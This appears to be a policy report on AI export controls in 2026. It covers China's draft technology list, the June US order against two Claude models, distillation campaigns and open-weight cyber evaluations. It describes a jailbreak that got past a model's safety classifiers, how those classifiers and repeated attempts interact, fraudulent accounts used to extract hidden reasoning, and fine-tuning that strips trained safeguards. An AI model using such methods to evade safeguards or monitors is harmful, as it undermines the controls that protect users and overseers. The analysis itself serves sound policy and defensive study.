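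Manus, a company that had developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. China's planning commission prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it would stay independent. In the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), Rong Zhihui credits the affair with pushing the government towards the new controls. Under the registration duty, officials would learn of such a sale before it closed.

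### Three tests for a restricted model

Rong reports that a large model's core technology is restricted if it meets any one of the following tests:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights)
- its capability ranks in the global top ten.

The first two tests can give very different results. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of training text, but many large models are sparse, which means that they use only a fraction of their weights on any one token. The estimate then becomes

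training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Training a sparse model with 2 trillion weights, of which it uses 50 billion at a time, on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations (6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13)). That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, although the model just meets the size test. Size is also easier to verify, because an official can count the weights in a file but has to rely on the developer's records for the training compute.

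The ranking test matters because a developer can stay below both numbers by building a smaller and better model. Rong gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and is in the top ten. A ranking also adjusts automatically as models improve, whereas algorithmic gains make a fixed compute threshold less effective every year. But a model's legal status can change even when nobody has modified it. While a company is negotiating a sale abroad, a competitor's release could push its model from tenth place to eleventh and remove the licence requirement, or a competitor's withdrawal could move it from eleventh to tenth and impose one. Scores also depend on how much inference compute a tester allows, so two honest testers may disagree about which model is tenth.

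Other entries depend on a model's training data or its purpose. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an outlet linked to the state broadcaster, the draft would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Both are categories in Chinese data-security law, and core data is the more sensitive. The draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict technology for finding software flaws with it. This attempts to separate attack from defence, though attackers and defenders can both use a tool that finds flaws.

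### Agents, access and publication

Agents, the systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools, have separate entries. Rong lists three abilities, any one of which makes an agent's technology restricted.

| Ability | Scale | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | chains of 20 or more subtasks | 80% accuracy in dividing up the task; 90% of subtasks succeed |
| Cooperation | 60 or more agents at once | at most twice the time of a single agent; 85% consistency |
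| Tool use | 200 or more outside tools | 90% accuracy in choosing a tool; 90% success when combining three or more |

These numbers are less demanding than they look. An agent that completes each of 20 subtasks with a probability of 90 per cent, with independent failures and no retries, finishes the whole chain only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). Real agents retry, so the true figure would be higher. All these percentages also depend on the tasks an examiner chooses, and on the scaffold as much as on the model. An agent that performs at a high level and is mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work would move from the restricted list to the prohibited one.

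Giving foreigners access to a restricted model counts as an export only if the technology moves from inside China to outside it, the ministry's spokesperson said in an interview published as CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). A company that offers the model through an API, an app or a web page is not exporting it. Installing the model on a customer's machines abroad is an export and needs a licence. If the company uses its own cloud abroad, where the ministry considers the risk easier to control, it can get the licence automatically. The spokesperson also exempted lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, so the ministry is evidently willing to let the weights of small versions leave China.

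The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases would count as exports, but they would receive automatic licences, which the ministry says amount to approval on filing. Rong counts three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. The draft would place no real restriction on the open versions of the first two, but it would restrict ERNIE 5.0, whose weights Baidu has kept private. Yet in a British and American government test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts.

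China's draft thus restricts a private sale to one identified foreign company but allows a release to the whole world, as 4E091 did. Unlike the American rule, it requires developers to file before publishing, so the ministry could stop granting licences automatically. There is little sign of that yet. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. However, the outlet was trying to reassure foreign readers that China remained open, and two companies in one week are little evidence of how officials would treat a model that worried them. Lawyers who took part in the consultation told the outlet that they were still waiting for clearer guidance on procedure.

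By late 2026, the United States and China had, on paper, reached nearly opposite positions. The United States had repealed its entry for weights and had, in one case, treated access as an export. China proposed to require licenses for transferring weights but not for providing access. The Chinese position is easier to reconcile with ordinary export law because sending a file abroad, unlike answering a query, resembles a shipment. It also suits Chinese companies, which can go on selling access overseas, but it does not restrict foreign users who need only a model's outputs.

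### Encryption in the 1990s

Governments have tried before to stop software from crossing borders. In the early 1990s the State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, in the same body of rules as weapons, and an American company needed a licence to export it. Officials generally let mass-market programs go if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. The length of a key determines how many possibilities an attacker has to try:

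number of keys = 2^(key length in bits)

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has so many that no computer could try them all. Netscape sold a 128-bit version of its leading web browser in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations to break a message from the export version in eight days. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

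The controls did not keep strong encryption in the country either. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and others soon put it on the internet and carried it abroad. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The rules did not apply to printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a later version and rebuilt the program from it. By 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

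Philip Karn, an engineer, asked permission to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the source code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but refused the disk, and in 1996 a federal judge upheld the refusal. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, won in a federal court in California, which ruled that source code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it was an unconstitutional prior restraint (censorship before publication). An appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999 but withdrew its decision that September to hear the case again, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 another appeals court held, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back without deciding whether the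 export controls were lawful, and the courts never settled how far the government may license the export of source code.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department in 1996. In January 2000 the department let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review, and let programmers post public source code if they notified the government. The government had been under pressure to loosen the rules because American companies were losing sales to foreign ones, online commerce needed strong encryption, the permitted keys were too weak to protect anyone, and it risked losing in court. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old, weak export-grade encryption, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using it.

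### Where the comparison with AI models holds

Export controls on encryption and on AI weights have both relied on a fixed number. The 40-bit limit on encryption keys became obsolete as attackers' computers got faster, and the threshold of 10^26 operations is becoming obsolete as training gets more efficient. Both kinds of control also cost a country's companies sales and deny buyers little if they can get something similar elsewhere. In January 2025 an American official told Axios that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of China's, so if a control on weights keeps similar models from buyers, it may do so for about that long.

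Model weights are much harder to reproduce than encryption software. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description and run it on a home computer, but nobody can work out a frontier model's weights from a paper about it. The weights have to come from a training run. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power. Printing the weights in a book to avoid the controls would be impractical, because 2 trillion weights at 1,000 to a page would fill 2 billion pages. Even compressed to 4 bits per weight, the file would be a terabyte, and holding it in memory would take 13 H100s. Controls on unpublished weights could therefore last longer than controls on encryption did, provided that the developer protects the file from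 theft and chooses not to publish it.

The free-speech argument is also less certain for weights. Junger won protection for source code because people write it and read it to share ideas. No programmer writes a model's weights, and a reader learns almost nothing from looking at them. But researchers study published weights to find out how models work, so a developer could argue that requiring a licence to publish them suppresses the exchange of ideas. The argument would be stronger for a university laboratory releasing a model with a paper than for a company sending weights to one customer under contract.

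## The June 2026 order against two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government used export law to control access to an AI model for the first time. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model, and the company switched both off for everyone.

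Customers had never received the models' weights. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that only access to a capability crossed borders. The order therefore tested whether export law can control a capability that runs as a service.

### Eighteen days in June

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers. No earlier letter had applied to every foreigner in the world.

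The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Both models were offline by midnight.

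Anthropic's engineers met department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

S&P Global (2026) later described this as a partial reversal. That fits the letter of 26 June, but the letter of 30 June had no exceptions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes it: "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Neither model was still subject to a licence requirement, but some practical limits remained. When Fable 5 returned, Mythos 5 was available again only to a group of American organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for other Glasswing partners. Anthropic had never offered Mythos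 5 to the public, so part of the limit was its own choice.

According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had also agreed in return to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

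### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity. The public heard the administration's case mainly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which he considered grave enough to speak of the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls against a company that had put a consumer product ahead of safety. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which stood to lose from a shutdown because it invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

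BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". There may have been another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials believed a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this with the company.

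Anthropic issued its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the evening of the order. It called the finding a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government. It contrasted the finding with a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of attacks. No tester had found one in thousands of hours, although Anthropic expected somebody eventually would. The company objected that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

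Anthropic then tried to reproduce the Amazon researchers' results with other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also disclosed, as Anthropic's first statement had not, that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, at least eight, could write the same demonstration, including its small model Haiku 4.5.

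This is good evidence that the results in the report gave an attacker nothing new, and officials could check it because the other models were on the market. It is weaker evidence about what a more persistent attacker might have obtained by the same method, since a few examples show only the minimum a technique can unlock. Anthropic answered that the technique exposed none of the capabilities that set Mythos apart. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Sacks may have known of results that other models could not match, but he did not describe any.

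### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic could not comply by blocking only foreigners because it had no reliable way to identify them. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, points out that people sign up with an email address and do not state their nationality. A provider can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but users can disguise their location with cheap software. Even an accurate location would not have been enough, because the deemed-export rule treated a French engineer in San Francisco as foreign, just like one in Lyon. Anthropic also could not check identity documents in one evening for what it described as hundreds of millions of users.

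Mythos 5 had few enough users that Anthropic might have been able to check each one in a few days. The letter of 26 June made this unnecessary by exempting the listed organisations and their foreign staff. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic, but the penalties gave the company a strong reason to avoid a filter that could miss some users.

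Nationality would have been a poor filter even if Anthropic could have checked it. An American could still have asked Fable 5 a question and sent the answer abroad. R Street notes that nothing in the order prevented this, although export law might have applied separately if the answer contained controlled technology.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act authorises the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of the risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

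The second provision was an odd basis for a worldwide ban. Under the order, a Canadian lawyer needed a licence to have Fable 5 draft a contract, because of a rule about foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use the models made possible. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual support for a finding of risk, but they know of no precedent for using such a finding to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or use. The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian lawyer online. That argument depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards would have stopped the officer, which was the point in dispute.

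Both grounds also require an export, and BIS had advised companies for years that remote use of software is not one. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. For them, export law requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either. Fable 5 users see the model's answers but not its weights or code.

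Commerce could reply that access amounts to a release because a foreign laboratory can use a model's answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is imperfect, since copying a model through its answers may be far more practical than reconstructing a program, but Commerce would still have to explain why the two cases differ.

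Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, mainly because it fits weights well and might fit some dangerous outputs. A control on weights alone would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, including some of the researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards. It would not have affected ordinary users.

Sanctions law would have suited a service better, and the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But according to the Harvard Law Review, the statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

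### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, asked the federal district court in Washington, DC, to vacate the order. The company was building Fable 5 into products that draft and manage legal cases, and it employed developers who worked from Canada. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, it argued that no export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that the models' outputs were informational materials.

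Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit produced no ruling on whether access to a model is an export. A similar order would raise the same question, but a court might not get to decide it if the government again withdrew the order within weeks.

### Questions from Congress

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what technical evidence the department had, whether other models had the same capability, when officials had first contacted Anthropic and whether they had asked it to fix the problem voluntarily. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the order and who would decide. The members understood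 section 4817 to require interagency work and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology, and asked whether it had done either.

At a budget hearing in July, Kessler said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter. This explains how BIS used the section 744.22 power, but it does not settle whether the department met the conditions of section 4817, the other ground that Lutnick had cited.

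The committee's criticism came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Ami Bera, another Democrat, doubted that the government could make the next developer come forward under the voluntary testing arrangement President Trump had set up on 2 June. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", so the order was already serving as a warning to other developers.

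When members asked who had assessed the danger, Kessler named CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very dangerous model, or CAISI may have formed its view after 12 June. The government has not published an assessment that would show which explanation is right.

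### What changed in the safeguards

Fable 5's main protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look harmful. A classifier can miss an attack or block an innocent request, and its designers have to choose which mistake it makes more often. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It regards this as a safety margin, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic believes this is what happened with the Amazon technique.

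During the shutdown Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8. If exactly 1 per cent of attempts got through, independently of one another, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Other safeguards therefore matter. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and a long run of blocked attempts is easy to notice. It also says the answers that do get through may lack the detail an attacker would need.

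The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic's tests of the other models are right, users of Fable 5 face these extra refusals so that the classifier can block results anyone could get elsewhere. Anthropic also set up a team to monitor reports of new jailbreaks around the clock and a programme for outside researchers to submit their findings. These measures may be more useful than the classifier because they also apply to techniques that nobody has found yet.

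### How the order did on the five tests

The order restricted access and worked within hours. It gave Anthropic about 90 minutes, compared with the 90 days data centres got under the November chip rule. That speed would be valuable against a model that was helping attackers break into a power grid. But the order covered only named models, not others with similar capabilities. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some American companies, including Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, kept Mythos Preview. That older model could also write working attacks, although only approved organisations could use it.

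A reported jailbreak set the order off, and no published standard said how serious a jailbreak had to be. Hoefer notes that CAISI already tests frontier models and that what the government lacks is a rule connecting its findings to consequences. Anthropic and its partners, Amazon among them, have since begun drafting a severity scale with four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
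- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily others can find it.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first two by Anthropic's account. An official who believed Sacks's account would score it much higher, so the scale needs a tester both sides trust.

Only Anthropic had to comply. Anyone could easily verify a complete shutdown by trying to use the models. If Anthropic had excluded only foreigners, neither the company nor BIS could have detected most breaches.

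The government could undo the order quickly, and Fable 5 was back a day after the withdrawal, but the lost time could not be recovered. A speaker quoted in Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) complained that the controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code". Customers had no notice or say when the controls began or when they ended. Spencer Fane adds that the withdrawal letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and offered no hearing or appeal. The firm had a client on one side of the dispute, but here it is describing the letter's terms.

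### Precaution, favouritism and foreign rivals

The best argument for the order is that a government cannot take back a dangerous capability once it has spread. Hoefer, who does not endorse the order, considers this argument stronger than its critics admit. If officials wait for proof that a model adds something new, they may act too late. On the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The argument is strongest for published weights, which nobody can recall. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off at any time, so waiting a few days for evidence carried less risk. Some risk remained because an attacker would keep whatever the model had already produced.

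Hoefer contrasts two standards. Under the first, the government restricts a model only if the model lets an adversary do materially more than existing tools allow. Under the second, it can restrict any model that has a sensitive capability. The second is easier to administer because officials do not need to know what every other model can do, but nearly every frontier model would meet it. Anthropic's defence relied on the first standard, and the government never said which one it was using.

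This silence made it harder to answer the charge of favouritism. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The judge in the lawsuit over that label called the government's supporting record "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. R Street regards the order as the selective use of export law against a disfavoured company, and warns that any later administration could use the same power against any developer it found inconvenient. There is also some evidence against favouritism. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s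 Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models that month, reportedly at the government's request, so officials were not worried only about Anthropic. Anthropic, however, received an order three days after release rather than a request beforehand.

Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Two days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and for the government to be able to block dangerous ones, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for the order. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* also quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, who found the order baffling because the administration was loosening controls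 on chips for China while cutting close allies off from the models.

In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, sees a risk that strict controls send buyers to other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own technology. He gives night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption as earlier examples. He doesn't advocate free export either, and thinks developers are deluding themselves if they believe a technical fix can be permanent. R Street calls the order an effective advertisement for building alternatives to American AI. These were predictions made without figures on lost customers, and few customers had time to switch in eighteen days. But foreign buyers already had a substitute for finding the flaws in the Amazon report, since Kimi K2.7 had found them too.

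## Distillation and open weights

A developer in Beijing can train a model on an American model's answers and acquire part of its capability without having its weights. Engineers call this distillation. If the developer then publishes the new model's weights, anyone in the world can download them. American licensing officials have little control over either step, because the answers are text that the American company routinely sells to its customers and the publisher is in another country.

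### How one model learns from another's answers

To distil a model, a developer collects its answers to a large number of questions and trains a second model to predict them. The training works as it does on any other text. For each answer the developer calculates a loss:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the second model assigned to the first token of the stronger model's answer, p₂ the probability it assigned to the second token, and so on. Adjusting the second model's weights to reduce the loss makes it more likely to give similar answers. The two models' weights can be entirely different. The second model learns mainly about the kinds of question the developer asked.

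Reasoning steps are especially useful for distillation. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which gives the second model only a few tokens to learn from and doesn't show how to reach the answer. A worked solution of 2,000 tokens adds 2,000 terms to the loss, each with information about how one step follows from the earlier ones. The second model can then use similar steps on other problems.

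Many providers therefore hide their models' full reasoning or show only a summary. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it withheld the raw reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Hiding the reasoning also prevents customers from checking the steps behind an answer.

### The advisory of September 2026

American companies made accusations of distillation before the White House did. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini, according to Lawfare. The Claude figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer could also reach. The White House took up the complaint in an April memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

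On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as CyberScoop reports. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* gives the allegations against each:

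| Company | Allegation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | extracting reasoning steps and reinforcement-learning data |
| StepFun | taking reasoning and coding capability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
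| Z.AI | billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies also said that the companies disguised their traffic with false accounts and intermediaries, and tried to obtain reasoning that the providers had hidden. The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

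Allegations this specific are harder to dismiss than a general complaint, but outsiders cannot check most of them because the account records belong to the American providers. Those providers also compete with the companies they accuse.

The agencies recommended that providers improve detection and share warning signs with one another. They also suggested subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. The Next Web objects that a provider will sometimes suspect the wrong customer. A hospital's software team could then receive worse code and have no way of knowing.

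China's Ministry of Commerce had already replied to the general charge on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said that the United States had no actual evidence and was applying a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also defended the practice, citing large American multinationals that consider distillation a widely used technique. The defence is partly right, because developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But the American complaint concerns false accounts and the use of a competitor's model against its terms.

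### How much of the narrowing gap distillation explains

If Chinese developers caught up mainly through distillation, the chip controls may have worked better than the narrowing gap suggests, and the United States should concentrate on controlling access to its models. Blocking distillers will achieve much less if those developers caught up mainly through their own research.

The American agencies regard distillation as central to the companies' progress. Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, warned in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that the campaigns "threaten to close the gap". China's ministry instead attributes that progress to the companies' own years of basic research.

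Distillation is useful but does not replace pre-training. Ten billion distilled tokens would be about 0.03 per cent of a training set of 30 trillion tokens, so a developer still needs its own data, chips and engineers. Distilled answers matter most in post-training, where a small amount of good material can greatly change a model's behaviour.

The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million, which they said left out the data DeepSeek had acquired through distillation. The queries may have been cheap. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $250,000. What the American companies spent building the models that produced the answers is a much larger omission.

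China's ministry cited the extremely short interval between American and Chinese releases as evidence against distillation. This argument is weak because a developer can collect answers continuously from a series of models and add the newest answers late in training.

### Contracts, trade secrets and sanctions

Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, so a provider can close a violator's account and sue for breach of contract. A lawsuit is of little use if the customer gave a false name and keeps its assets in China.

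Trade-secret law has worked against people who take internal files. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The law fits a model's answers less well because the provider sells them to the public. American law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret but allows reverse engineering, and someone who uses a false account to distill a model is arguably doing both. A provider would have a better case if the distiller had extracted reasoning that the provider deliberately hid.

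An article in Just Security argues that technical defences have not been enough, and recommends a series of escalating sanctions. The government could put distillers on the Entity List, which would cut them off from American chips and other goods. A listing might not cut them off from American models, because the law is unsettled on whether access to a model is an export. The president could go further and forbid Americans to deal with a company at all under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That could cover API access, although a company might invoke the statute's protection for informational materials. Two other lists, both of Chinese companies with military ties, would mainly restrict American investment and Pentagon contracts.

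Researchers at Fudan University expect the dispute to lead to export controls and sanctions aimed more directly at models and algorithms. Sanctions could deter the next campaign, but they cannot remove what a model has already learned. Sanctions that covered the use of Chinese models would also hurt some Americans. China's ministry noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to these models.

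### Why a release of weights is final

The provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, fix its safeguards, ban a customer or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses all these options when it publishes the weights, because people can copy them and run the model on private machines.

Safeguards trained into the model do not last either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an AISI finding that a few dozen training examples can remove them in minutes. It adds that researchers have done the same to closed models through the providers' own customisation services, and concludes that restricting weights misses the real vulnerability. But a provider can inspect or shut down its customisation service, and it loses that control over a model once it publishes the weights.

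Every control that depends on access, such as an identity check, nationality rule or account ban, keeps a capability from someone only until an open-weight model has it too. A control on a distiller can also fail if the distiller publishes its model, because everyone else then gets the copied capability without querying the original. China's draft controls would not prevent this, since they would automatically grant licences for open-source releases.

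Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and holding them in memory takes about 18 H100s even in compressed form. Few people own that many chips, so most users will rent them or pay a company to host the model. A government could require hosts to check their customers, but the November chip rule would not require checks at this scale, because 18 H100s have a total processing performance of about 284,000, or 2.4 per cent of the rule's threshold.

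Open weights also have benefits that closed services lack. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to anyone, and no provider can change the model or switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge for countries that could lose access to American models, as many did in June.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their results appear in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

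The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, passing a series of milestones. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks, scored 24 per cent. The most serious milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 reached it on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20.

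The second test is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable finished it in six and seven of ten attempts.

The first result is statistically firmer than the second. Kimi K3 achieved code execution in none of the 41 tasks, so its true rate on similar tasks is probably below 9 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the closed models. The second result, one success in ten, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

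The evaluators gave Kimi K3 initial access to a network with a route deliberately built in for attackers and no active defenders. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so its overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone.

They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. An ordinary customer would have got less help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so the gap in what an attacker could obtain may have been smaller than the gap in scores.

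### Newer measurements

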